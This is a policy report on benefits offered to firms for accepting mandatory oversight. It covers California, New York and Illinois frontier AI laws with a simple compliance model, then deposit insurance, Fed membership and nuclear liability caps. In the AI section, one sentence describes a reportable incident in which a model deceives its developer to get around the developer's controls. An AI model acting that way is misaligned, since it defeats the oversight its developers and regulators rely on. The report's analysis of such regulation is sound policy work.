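# Benefits offered to AI developers for complying with mandatory oversight

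## Why regulators offer benefits for oversight that is already mandatory

Governments oversee dangerous industries mostly through mandatory rules. A firm must register, open its books, let inspectors in and report its accidents, and it is penalized if it refuses. In several industries, governments also offer benefits. Supervised banks get deposit insurance, American nuclear operators get a cap on their liability, and airline staff who report their own mistakes get protection from penalties. An inducement is a benefit that a regulator or a law gives to firms that take part in oversight or meet its duties. The backstop penalty is the sanction for staying out or breaking the rules, and it applies whatever inducements are on offer.

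Lawmakers have begun to combine benefits with mandatory oversight for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois all regulate models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on the handful of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. European Union law offers developers easier proof of compliance and supervised testing, while American statutes and bills offer legal protection and uniform rules in return for audits.

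Such benefits take public money or staff time, or weaken the public's rights against the firm. If the firm would have behaved the same way without the benefit, the public gets nothing in return. The case for a benefit therefore depends on what the legal duty does and doesn't achieve by itself.

### How firms get around a duty

A developer can avoid a state's mandatory oversight by leaving the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers only frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it does not apply to a developer with no staff or users there. A threat to leave is hard to take seriously in a market as large as New York, though less so in a small state. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports a warning from Matt Schruers, head of the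 Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, that inconsistent state rules could drive some services out of states where compliance becomes too difficult. Schruers was thinking mainly of smaller businesses, which are not the ones that frontier laws burden most, and the report gives no example of a service that has left.

A firm that stays can comply in form only. California's SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it would judge a model capable of catastrophe, the safeguards it would then apply, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer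 chooses the thresholds itself, and it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A vague framework is easier to comply with than an exacting one, so the law gives developers an incentive to write vague ones.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further and requires an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor still assesses the developer largely against the developer's own document. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although the act bars other financial ties between them and any fee that depends on the result. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who spoke on a panel with Schruers, said his state has yet to resolve this conflict of interest. Keith also reports Schruers's objection that nobody has settled what an AI audit would measure.

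Outsiders would never learn of some breaches. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident that a developer must report. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and news of those tends to get out. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside any test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Probably only the developer's staff would see this, and they would also be the first to judge whether the increase was material. The reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident (California, 15 days) or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred (New York and Illinois, 72 hours). California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees who disclose serious dangers, which makes it more likely, though still not likely, that a concealed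 breach comes out.

Firms can also lobby to change the law itself. MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate* recalls the technology industry's major lobbying campaigns over SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In New York, industry pressure led to a final RAISE Act with lighter requirements than the version the legislature first passed, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that SB 53 was also weakened before it passed. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and some categories of incident were narrowed to those that cause actual harm. These changes are consistent with lobbying but don't prove that it caused them. Lobbying can also fail, as when CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026 and he signed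 it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

A valuable benefit could plausibly give a company less reason to leave a regulatory regime or spend money weakening it. Whether it would also stop the company from hiding a breach is a separate question.

### Participation and compliance

Participation means entering the regime by registering, giving the regulator access to records, and submitting models or reports. Compliance means actually meeting the regime's duties after entering, even when a breach would be hard to detect. A benefit can persuade a developer to participate without making it any more likely to comply.

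The algebra comes from a model published in August 2026 to illustrate how a global AI agreement might hold together. Its author has no formal training in computer science or game theory. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the model is useful because it is simple enough to check by hand. All amounts of money use the same scale, which could be billions of euros in present value.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
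|---|---|---|
| V | Value to the firm of the service it gets inside the regime | 0.48 |
| C | Cost of complying | 0.20 |
| G | Additional gain from a secret breach | 0.35 |
| H | Cost of hiding the breach | 0.10 |
| F | The fine, or another loss of the same weight | to be found |
| p | Chance that a cheating firm suffers the sanction | 0.50 |
| q | Chance that an honest firm suffers it by mistake | 0.06 |

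A developer has three options. If it joins and behaves honestly, it ends up with V − C − qF. If it joins and cheats, it saves the cost of complying, pockets the gain from the breach, pays to hide it and runs a larger risk of the fine, which comes to V + G − H − pF. If it stays outside, it gets zero. Joining honestly beats staying outside when

V − C − qF > 0.

This is the participation condition. Honest conduct beats cheating when V − C − qF is greater than V + G − H − pF, and that simplifies to the compliance condition:

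(p − q)F > G + C − H.

With the example values, the right-hand side of the compliance condition is 0.45 and the gap between p and q is 0.44, so the fine has to exceed about 1.02. The participation condition caps the fine at about 4.67, because an honest firm that fears a mistaken fine will stay away if the fine is too large. Better detection (a higher p) makes cheating less attractive without discouraging honest firms from participating. Fewer mistakes (a lower q) make cheating less attractive and participation more attractive to honest firms.

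A payoff of zero for staying outside suits a voluntary club. Under a mandatory regime, staying out has a price. Call it B: either the backstop penalty, weighted by the chance of incurring it, or the profit from a market that the firm has to give up. The participation condition becomes

V + B > C + qF.

At a fine of 1.02 the right-hand side is about 0.26. Either a backstop or a service worth more than that is enough to bring the firm in, and the two are interchangeable unit for unit. A government that can close off a large market can therefore get firms to participate without giving them anything, while one with a small market or a weak penalty may need the service. The Illinois General Assembly set a charge of $1,000 for each day that a large frontier developer fails to file its disclosure statement. That is $365,000 a year, or less than a tenth of one per cent of the revenue of the smallest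 company that the duty covers. If firms register in Illinois, it will be because filing is cheap and openly defying a statute is embarrassing, and hardly because of the daily charge.

Now look at what is missing from the compliance condition. V has cancelled out. The cheating firm enjoys the service exactly as the honest firm does, so the service gives it no reason to stop cheating. Doubling V from 0.48 to 0.96 would make membership far more attractive and leave the smallest sufficient fine at 1.02. The model's author ran a version of this test at a fine of 1.46, where the two margins (the amounts by which joining beats staying out, and honesty beats cheating) happen to be equal:

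| Change, all else equal | Margin for joining | Margin for honest conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Value of the service halved | −0.048 | 0.192 |
| Fine halved | 0.236 | −0.129 |
| Detection of cheats halved | 0.192 | −0.173 |
| Gain from a breach up by half | 0.192 | 0.017 |

Halving the value of the service drives firms out but doesn't change how honest the remaining firms are. Halving the fine makes cheating profitable, but because it also makes membership more attractive, a regulator who measured success by the number of members would consider it an improvement.

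In the model, V grows with the share of frontier AI capacity that is inside the regime and credibly verified. A system for sharing incident reports, for example, is of little use to a sole member. The example puts that share at 60 per cent, and at a fine of 1.46 joining is worthwhile only if the share is above 36 per cent. If five developers of equal size made up the frontier, one that joined alone would be worse off, because coverage would be only 20 per cent, but two members would bring coverage to 40 per cent and both would benefit. Each developer might therefore wait for another to join first. A mandate that binds all five on the same day removes the waiting, which is a reason to attach a service to a compulsory regime even where the penalty alone would bring everyone in.

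### Making the service part of the penalty

V comes back into the compliance condition if a firm that the regulator catches loses the service as well as paying the fine. The honest firm then risks F + V with chance q, the cheating firm risks F + V with chance p, and honesty wins when

(p − q)(F + V) > G + C − H.

This extension and the term B above are this report's own additions to the published model. With the example values, the total threat, F + V, still has to exceed 1.02. The service now supplies 0.48 of that, a little under half, so the smallest sufficient fine falls from about 1.02 to about 0.54.

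That is useful when the law keeps fines low. New York and Illinois cap the civil penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives California's ceiling as $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Under the compliance condition, with the example's values for p and q, a $1 million fine deters only breaches that gain the firm less than $440,000, including the compliance costs it saves and after subtracting the cost of concealment. In practice, bad publicity and lost customers add to F, perhaps by a great deal. But the statutory fine alone is a weak deterrent, and the threat of losing a service the company values highly could make up part of the shortfall.

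Several things can weaken this effect. The regulator has to be willing to withdraw the service, but if the service is a safety test or warnings about other companies' accidents, withdrawing it from a firm that has just misbehaved may leave the public worse off. Firms will notice the regulator's reluctance and discount the threat. Honest firms can also lose the service by mistake, so a high q does more damage than before. And if a private supplier offers something similar, the firm loses only the difference in value. If the developer in the example could buy 0.40 of the 0.48 elsewhere, the threat of withdrawal would be worth 0.08, and the smallest sufficient fine would be about 0.94, almost as high as without the threat.

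The model considers only one developer making one decision with fixed values, and it weighs uncertain outcomes by their averages. Real companies deal with regulators for years and watch what happens to their competitors. Adding these complications would not bring V back into the compliance condition if developers who cheat keep the service.

### Lower penalties for firms that report themselves

Withdrawing a benefit hurts firms that the regulator has caught, while a lower penalty for firms that report their own violations gives those not yet caught a reason to come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the economic case for this discount.

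In their basic model, an authority examines people or firms at random and sanctions those it finds in breach. Anyone who confesses beforehand pays a smaller but certain sanction and is not examined. An offender will confess if the certain sanction is no larger than the expected one, which is the full sanction multiplied by the chance of an examination. If the fine is €10 million and the chance of examination is one in five, the authority should charge those who confess €2 million or slightly less. This 80 per cent discount does not weaken deterrence, because a firm considering a breach expects to lose €2 million whether it confesses afterwards or keeps quiet.

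Kaplow and Shavell find two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves the cost of investigating people who have confessed, and offenders who dislike risk face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. They add in a footnote that early reports can limit the damage, as when a company reports a toxic spill while there is still time to contain it. For AI incidents, this benefit may matter more than the other two.

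The scheme depends on the threat of examination. As the chance of an examination falls towards zero, so does the sanction that anyone would accept voluntarily, and at zero there is nothing to discount. Where inspectors have to be on site anyway, as with police who watch a road, confessions save little or nothing. The paper also allows for examiners who make mistakes. A potential offender then compares the gain from the breach with the sanction multiplied by the difference between a guilty party's chance of punishment and an innocent party's. This product is the (p − q)F term in the compliance condition, so the paper provides a reputable precedent for this part of the amateur model of 2026.

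Offenders often keep quiet even when reporting themselves would reduce their penalty. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount may be too small for the actual chance of detection, that some offenders underestimate their risk or do not realise they are in breach, and that others know from their own circumstances that nobody is likely to find out. The last explanation fits frontier developers well. A company whose model has misbehaved on its internal systems knows much better than any regulator how few people saw it, so a discount set for the average case will not persuade it to report. Kaplow and Shavell also thought that discounts in practice were often modest even where punishment was far from certain. The Illinois act scales penalties to the severity of the violation and contains no reduction for a developer that reports its own violation.

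### Five questions to ask of any inducement

The two conditions suggest what to look for in each industry and each AI proposal.

1. What is the benefit worth to the firm? A company with billions in revenue and its own testing staff may put a low price on a service that a small company would value highly.
2. Is the benefit excludable, meaning that the regulator can withhold it from firms that do not take part? Published research helps everyone, members or not. A place in a testing programme can be excludable.
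3. Can the firm get the same thing elsewhere? Only the advantage over the best alternative counts towards V.
4. Does the firm lose the benefit if it breaks the rules? If it keeps the benefit, V drops out of the compliance condition, however large it is.
5. Which duty is the benefit tied to? A reward for registering produces registrations, and a reward for filing reports produces reports. Neither need make a model any safer.

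### AI duties now in force

As of early December 2026, frontier developers have few binding duties that benefits could induce them to meet. In the European Union, the AI Act's obligations on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to a survey of American rules by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The Illinois act and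 its filing requirement take effect the same day, and its framework and audit duties follow in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit mandate as the first in the United States. There is no federal mandate. The White House has relied on voluntary commitments, and the bills in Congress that would require audits, incident reports or pre-deployment evaluation (testing a model for dangerous capabilities or failures before its release) have not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking one of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. None of the three speakers on the panel that Keith covered predicted a comprehensive federal law within a year.

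## Banking: central-bank services and deposit insurance in return for supervision

An American bank can get its charter from the federal government or from a state. Federally chartered banks, called national banks, must belong to the Federal Reserve System (the Fed), the country's central bank. State banks may join, and a national bank can leave the Fed by switching to a state charter. Until 1980, banks could therefore choose whether to accept the Fed's requirements, and the Fed offered its members services in return.

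### Why banks left the Federal Reserve

A member bank had to set aside part of its customers' deposits as reserves, either as cash in its vault or as a balance at the Fed that earned no interest. In return it got free services, such as cheque clearing, and access to the discount window, through which the Fed lends to banks that are short of cash. Most non-members could keep their reserves in assets that paid interest, or on deposit with a larger commercial bank, called a correspondent. Correspondents also sold many of the services the Fed provided.

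Holding idle reserves cost banks little while interest rates were low, but the cost rose as rates climbed with inflation. *Proposals to Facilitate the Implementation of Monetary Policy* (Miller, 1979), the Fed chairman's testimony to Congress, reported a staff estimate that membership cost banks more than $650 million a year, or about 9 per cent of their pre-tax profits. For banks with less than $10 million in deposits, the cost was over 20 per cent of profits. These estimates were net of the value of the Fed's services.

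According to a list of banks in Miller's testimony, at the end of 1977 Birmingham Trust National Bank in Alabama, a member with $829 million in deposits, had to keep about $40 million at the Fed without interest. Central Bank of Birmingham, a non-member in the same city with $511 million in deposits, had to keep nothing there. At 6 per cent interest, the member's balance would have earned about $2.4 million a year.

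Goodfriend and Hargraves (1983), in *A Historical Assessment of the Rationales and Functions of Reserve Requirements*, trace the decline in Federal Reserve membership back to 1950, when about half of all banks were members and held 86 per cent of deposits. By 1976, 40 per cent of banks were members and held 74 per cent of deposits. Banks then began leaving faster. LeMaistre (1978), in *Statement on Federal Reserve Membership Act of 1978*, counted 108 banks that had left since the start of 1977, and by mid-1978 the members' share of deposits was below 72 per cent. Members left fastest in New England, where savings institutions and commercial banks had begun to compete by offering chequing accounts that paid interest. Miller had a motive for blaming the reserve rule, but this regional pattern supports him, since idle reserves cost banks most where they had to pay interest on deposits.

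The Fed tried to make membership cheaper. From 1959 banks could count vault cash towards their reserves, from 1968 they could base the requirement on deposits from two weeks earlier, and in 1972 the Fed reduced the requirement for small banks. Goodfriend and Hargraves interpret all three changes as attempts to keep members. The Fed then proposed to pay interest on reserves, which would have removed most of the reason to leave. But the Fed hands nearly all its profits to the Treasury, so taxpayers would have paid for it. When the Fed suggested in 1978 that it could go ahead without legislation, the chairmen of the House and Senate banking committees called the idea "a blatant usurpation of Congressional powers". The following year the Treasury said it could not accept any solution that cost it $200 million or more a year.

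### The Monetary Control Act of 1980

Congress instead required every institution that takes deposits to hold reserves on the Fed's terms, whether or not it was a member. It did so through the Monetary Control Act, part of a larger banking law that President Carter signed in March 1980. According to the Chicago Fed's *The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980*, the basic requirement was 3 per cent of the first $25 million in transaction accounts (those that customers use for payments) and 12 per cent of the rest. Non-members had eight years to reach the full requirement. Members' requirements fell, mostly over four years, and the Fed's staff expected the balances that members had to keep at the Fed to shrink from about $32 billion to about $14 billion.

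The act also opened the discount window to every institution that held transaction accounts or business time deposits, on the same terms as members. These institutions gained access to the Fed's payment services too, but the services were no longer free. The fees had to cover the full cost of each service (Robinson, *Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980*). Membership stayed voluntary, but a bank could no longer escape the reserve requirement by leaving. Volcker (1980), Miller's successor, defended membership on the ground that members helped to choose the directors of the regional Reserve Banks.

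Congress could not safely have opened the Fed's services to non-members before requiring them to hold reserves. Miller had warned that even more banks would then leave, since they would lose nothing by going. Before 1980 the Fed could withhold its services from non-members, which gave banks some reason to stay. But in terms of the participation condition, the value of the services (V) was less than the cost of compliance (C) for many banks, and staying out carried no penalty (B was zero). The act lowered C for members and made staying out illegal. The services explain little of the result, since banks now had to pay for them.

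Central-bank services can make a compulsory regime work better even when they are too weak an incentive to attract volunteers. Miller argued that the discount window protected the financial system less well as the share of banks that could use it shrank, and that payments became riskier as more of them passed through private correspondents, which could run short of cash themselves. Wider access reduced both risks.

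It is less clear whether the duty itself did much good. The Fed wanted universal reserve requirements because it thought they would help it control the money supply. LeMaistre, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), opposed them and cited several studies that found no such need. In one, the economist Dennis Starleaf simulated 1962 to 1972 as if all banks had been subject to the Fed's reserve rules, and found that the money supply would have varied more. Goodfriend and Hargraves also concluded that the structure of reserve requirements had basically not mattered to monetary control as the Fed practised it. In their view, the requirements had mainly raised money for the Treasury.

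Banks complied with the reserve requirement but also found legal ways to reduce the reserves they had to hold. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Allow Federal Reserve Banks to Pay Interest on Reserve Balances* describes how they moved customers' money out of transaction accounts with the Fed's permission. The Fed began paying interest on reserves in 2008 and cut the requirement to zero in 2020. Banks kept using the Fed's payment services after the end of the requirement that Congress had tied to them.

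### Deposit insurance

Deposit insurance is a much stronger inducement. The FDIC, a federal agency created in 1933, repays depositors if an insured bank fails. The 1980 law raised the limit from $40,000 to $100,000, and it is now $250,000 for each depositor at each bank. Customers below the limit have no reason to withdraw their money when they hear bad news, and they accept lower interest than they would from a bank that might lose it. Uninsured customers do have a reason to withdraw. Most deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the limit, and in March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day.

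Banks pay risk-based premiums for the insurance and accept close supervision. Federal or state examiners generally inspect each insured bank every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is smaller and in good condition. Banks must also hold a minimum of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the insurer lose anything. A 1991 law requires regulators to restrict a bank's growth and dividends as its capital runs down. If its tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators must normally take control of the bank within 90 days.

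The FDIC can also terminate a bank's insurance if the bank operates unsafely or breaks the law. The agency first notifies the bank and its main supervisor, which gives the bank a chance to correct the problem, and the bank can contest the decision at a hearing. If the FDIC goes ahead, existing deposits stay insured for between six months and two years, but new ones are not insured. Few ordinary banks could survive this, since depositors would leave as soon as they heard. Regulators therefore usually prefer milder orders, or close a failing bank outright. Most banks can't give up the insurance voluntarily either, because federal law requires it of national banks and most states require it of the banks they charter, so in practice it is a condition of operating.

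Insurance also weakens a check on banks, because insured depositors have little reason to care how a bank invests their money. This contributes to what economists call moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Suppose a bank has $100 to lend, of which $92 comes from insured depositors and $8 from its owners. Safe loans will bring back $102. Risky loans will bring back either $120 or $80, with equal probability, for an average of $100, which is $2 less than the safe loans. Leaving aside interest and premiums, the results are as follows.

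| Owners' capital | Owners' return from safe loans | Owners' average return from risky loans | Insurer's average loss on risky loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $10 | $14 | $6 |
| $16 | $18 | $18 | $2 |
| $20 | $22 | $20 | $0 |

The owners do better with the risky loans when they have $8 at stake, because they keep the gains and the insurer covers most of the losses. With more than $16 at stake, they prefer the safe loans. Capital rules thus restore the incentive to be careful that the insurance had removed.

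This went badly after the 1980 law, which raised the insurance limit and gave savings and loan associations a wider choice of investments. These associations specialised in home mortgages, and many were already in trouble because they earned fixed returns on old mortgages while the interest they paid on deposits kept rising. Insurance allowed the weakest to keep attracting deposits and gamble on recovery. Many associations failed later in the decade, and taxpayers bore most of the cost.

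Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (2002), in *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?*, looked for the same effect in 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. After allowing for economic conditions, they found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely. The effect was stronger where schemes covered more of depositors' money, had a standing fund, or were run by governments rather than by the banks. It was also stronger where governments had deregulated interest rates, which gave banks more freedom to bid for deposits and take risks with them.

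The damage was greatest in countries with weak institutions. The study's explanation is that good institutions, including effective bank supervision, limit the risks that insurance would otherwise encourage. This is plausible, but the study used broad indicators of institutional quality, such as the rule of law, and did not measure supervision directly. Countries with strong legal systems also differ in many other ways, so the results support the case for supervision but don't show how much of the protection comes from it.

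In the compliance condition, moral hazard raises G, the gain from breaking the rules. A bank with cheap insured deposits profits more from hiding risky loans than one whose depositors watch its risks. Insurance therefore gives banks a reason to accept detection and penalties but also increases the need for them. Examiners don't always succeed. The Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank found that Fed supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The government then protected all of the bank's depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit, which gives large depositors less reason to be careful in the future.

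### Exclusion from the payment system

In one dispute, a bank is seeking access to the Fed's services. A master account is a bank's account at a regional Reserve Bank, and it gives the bank direct access to the Fed's payment networks. A bank without one has to go through a partner bank that has one, which adds cost and risk (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA files amicus brief urging Tenth Circuit to affirm dismissal*, 2024).

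Custodia Bank, a Wyoming bank that serves the cryptocurrency business, applied to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City for a master account in 2020. It also applied for Fed membership, which would have brought it under federal supervision. In June 2022 it sued over the delay, and in January 2023 the Fed rejected both applications. The Kansas City Fed cited concerns about Custodia's crypto-related business model.

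The lawsuit was about whether the Monetary Control Act of 1980 lets the Fed refuse an account to an eligible non-member bank. Custodia Bank's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) relied on the act's statement that the Fed "shall" provide its services to eligible non-members. The American Bankers Association, which supported the Fed, pointed to an older provision under which a Reserve Bank "may" accept deposits. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit sided with the Fed. In March 2026 it declined to rehear the case, although three judges wanted to, according to its order in *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2026). One of them argued in dissent that the act entitles every eligible non-member to an account, as Orrick's *Tenth Circuit declines en banc review of Fed's power* (2026) reports. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court refused to take the case,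 which left the Fed's discretion in place, according to The Block's *Supreme Court rejects Custodia Bank's bid for Fed master account* (2026).

The value of direct access to the Fed depended on whether private banks were willing to provide a substitute. In the 1970s, ordinary banks left the Fed because correspondent banks were happy to serve them. Winston Taylor, a law firm that filed a brief on Custodia's side, says that supervisory measures effectively cut many crypto businesses off from banks between 2022 and 2025, so a crypto bank could not count on finding a partner. The firm's *Challenging A Framework That Lets Discretion Override Statutory Access* quotes an appeals judge who called the denial of an account "akin to a death sentence". That is an exaggeration, since Custodia was still pursuing its case six years after it applied, but a bank without an account depends on partners that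 can drop it at any time.

Custodia's willingness to join the Fed suggests that a firm will accept a lot of oversight in return for a service it can't easily replace. But the Kansas City Fed rejected Custodia's business model rather than citing a violation the firm could correct. Exclusion gives a firm little reason to behave better if doing so can't earn it access.

In March 2026 the banking arm of the crypto exchange Kraken became the first crypto company to obtain a master account. The Fed has proposed a more limited account that would pay no interest and give no access to the discount window. Winston Taylor reports that the Fed aims to finish the rule by the end of 2026 and has paused decisions on pending applications. Community banks object that the new institutions do not face the same regulation as they do. Custodia has told the Supreme Court that a limited account would not be enough,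 partly because the balance would earn no interest, a complaint that member banks also made in the 1970s.

### The five questions applied to banking

The Fed's services in the 1970s were excludable, but for many banks they were worth less than the interest that members gave up, and correspondent banks sold substitutes. The Fed's services were also tied to holding reserves, which had little bearing on whether a bank was run safely. Deposit insurance is worth far more, since no private insurer could credibly match the government's promise, and a bank that behaves badly enough can lose it. It also comes with capital rules and examinations that deal directly with the risks banks take, some of which the insurance itself encourages. A master account is excludable and, for a crypto bank, hard to replace, but in Custodia's case the Fed used it to control entry rather than to reward good conduct afterwards.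 Of these benefits, deposit insurance is the most likely to have improved compliance as well as participation, mostly because of the examinations and capital rules that come with it.

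## Nuclear power: a liability cap, pooled insurance and peer inspection

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the main inducement in American nuclear power, limits what reactor owners must pay the public after an accident. Unlike deposit insurance, it protects the company directly. In exchange, owners must buy insurance, give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, and help pay for accidents at one another's plants. After a partial meltdown in 1979, they also set up their own inspection body, whose findings now affect what they pay to insure their plants.

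### Why companies would not build without a cap

In the 1950s the federal government wanted private companies to build reactors, but nobody knew how likely a serious accident was. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause about $7 billion in property damage. Insurers had no past claims on which to base a price, and most utilities would not build without affordable cover. Suppliers of reactors and parts had the same worry, since victims could sue them too. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a consultants' report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, Congress passed the law to make money available for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment.

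Under the 1957 arrangement, insurers pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover for each plant. The government promised to pay the next $500 million, and liability was capped at $560 million. Plant owners took on the liability for everyone involved, including their suppliers. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's promise with payments from other reactor owners. For reactors of less than 100 megawatts, the $560 million limit still applies, and the government still pays whatever the owner's insurance does not.

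The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calls the liability limits crucial to the start of the nuclear industry, and reports that the industry still considers them a prerequisite for any new reactor. The second claim is hard to test because the companies making it have an interest in keeping the cap.

The NRC's authority to cover new reactors expires periodically, although reactors already covered keep their protection for as long as they operate. Congress has extended the authority five times, most recently in 2024, by 40 years, to the end of 2065. Arceneaux and colleagues note that Congress reviewed the act at each earlier extension and changed the terms where it saw a need. Congress can still amend the act at any time, but the industry will not need to seek another extension for 40 years.

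### Following an accident through the layers

Suppose an accident at a large American reactor does $20 billion of damage to the public. At the current amounts, the bill divides up like this:

| Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer of the damaged plant's site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The owners of all 95 covered reactors, at $158.0 million a reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
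| The same owners, through a 5 per cent surcharge of $7.9 million a reactor | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | $3.7 billion | $20 billion |

The $500 million comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies and the only seller of this cover. The law requires each site to carry as much cover as is available on the market. The American Nuclear Society says the amount last rose in January 2024, from $450 million. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium in 2025 was about $1.5 million per site.

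The $158.0 million is a retrospective premium, which owners pay only after an accident at any site has used up that site's own insurance. It is the same for every reactor, however well its owner runs it. Owners pay at most $24.7 million a reactor in any one year, so the full amount would take more than six years to collect. The annual limit protects owners from a cash crisis but could delay compensation to victims. Once the surcharge is spent, victims depend on Congress, which has committed itself to considering further relief, but the act does not specify where the money would come from.

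Claims from an American nuclear accident have not yet exceeded the site's own insurance. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, when insurers had $140 million available. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families returned the unspent money as asked. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003.

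### Whether the cap weakens care

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it relieves the industry of part of the cost of its worst accidents. Estimates of the subsidy's size vary widely. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor. In 1998, Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the method and cut the estimate to about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office arrived at about $600,000 and called its figure very uncertain.

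A rough calculation shows why the estimates differ so much. The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. Liability for a similar accident at an American plant would be capped at $47.8 billion, because owners would pay the retrospective premium once for each damaged reactor. At least $42 billion of the damage would exceed the cap. The cap is therefore worth about $420,000 a year to a plant if its annual chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000, or $4.2 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Nobody can measure the chance of such a rare event well enough to choose between these figures.

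The effect on safety depends on how much of the damage falls on the company that has the accident. In the $20 billion example, an owner with a single reactor would contribute about $166 million, or less than 1 per cent. Most of the rest would fall on its competitors and insurers. The pool therefore weakens an owner's incentive to prevent accidents, even those with damage below the cap.

However, removing the cap would not make a utility worth $5 billion behave as if it had $90 billion to lose, because it would go bankrupt long before paying that much. Owners also have a lot to lose besides public claims. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, many times what the insurers paid to the public, and the damaged reactor never ran again. Every owner needs a licence from the NRC, which can order a plant to shut down.

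The history does not strongly support the further reply that pooled premiums give each owner a reason to watch the others. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that Congress created the retrospective premium in 1975, but owners did not begin to police one another until after Three Mile Island. The prospect of a premium they might never owe apparently did not motivate them.

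American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, carries out its own site inspections and adds a surcharge to the premiums of plants that do badly. Trout cites research which found that the insurer's engineering scores correlate with the NRC's reports, so the scores seem to reflect real differences between plants. But a 50 per cent surcharge on the average premium would cost only $750,000 a year, less than a large reactor typically earns from a day's electricity sales.

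The government covers the entire liability of the contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, up to $16.6 billion per accident, so liability gives them almost no reason to be careful. Congress instead allowed the department to fine them for safety violations and made knowing and wilful violations by their staff a crime.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault. A valve then stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. A valve had stuck in the same way 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant of similar design in Ohio. Operators there made a similar mistake but recovered in time. Nobody passed a clear warning to the crew at Three Mile Island.

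The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta before the end of 1979. The title of the standard account of INPO, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the owners' position after the accident, when they realised that one badly run plant could turn the public and the regulators against all of them.

INPO collects reports of faults and circulates the lessons. It also sends teams, which include engineers on loan from other companies, to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The teams watch the operators at work, compare the plant with the industry's best practice and give it an overall rating. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but Rees describes closed annual meetings at which the head of INPO showed chief executives how each company's plants had scored. Executives who might have treated a regulator's criticism as a legal matter were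 much more troubled by scoring near the bottom in front of their peers.

When embarrassment was not enough, INPO could turn to the government. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had for years been pressing the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to improve. According to Rees, INPO got the company's two most senior executives to leave by letting the NRC see INPO's damning assessment. Trout agrees with Rees that the NRC's power to revoke licences is still important when peer pressure fails. In the terms used for the banks, INPO's influence rests on a backstop penalty that it does not control.

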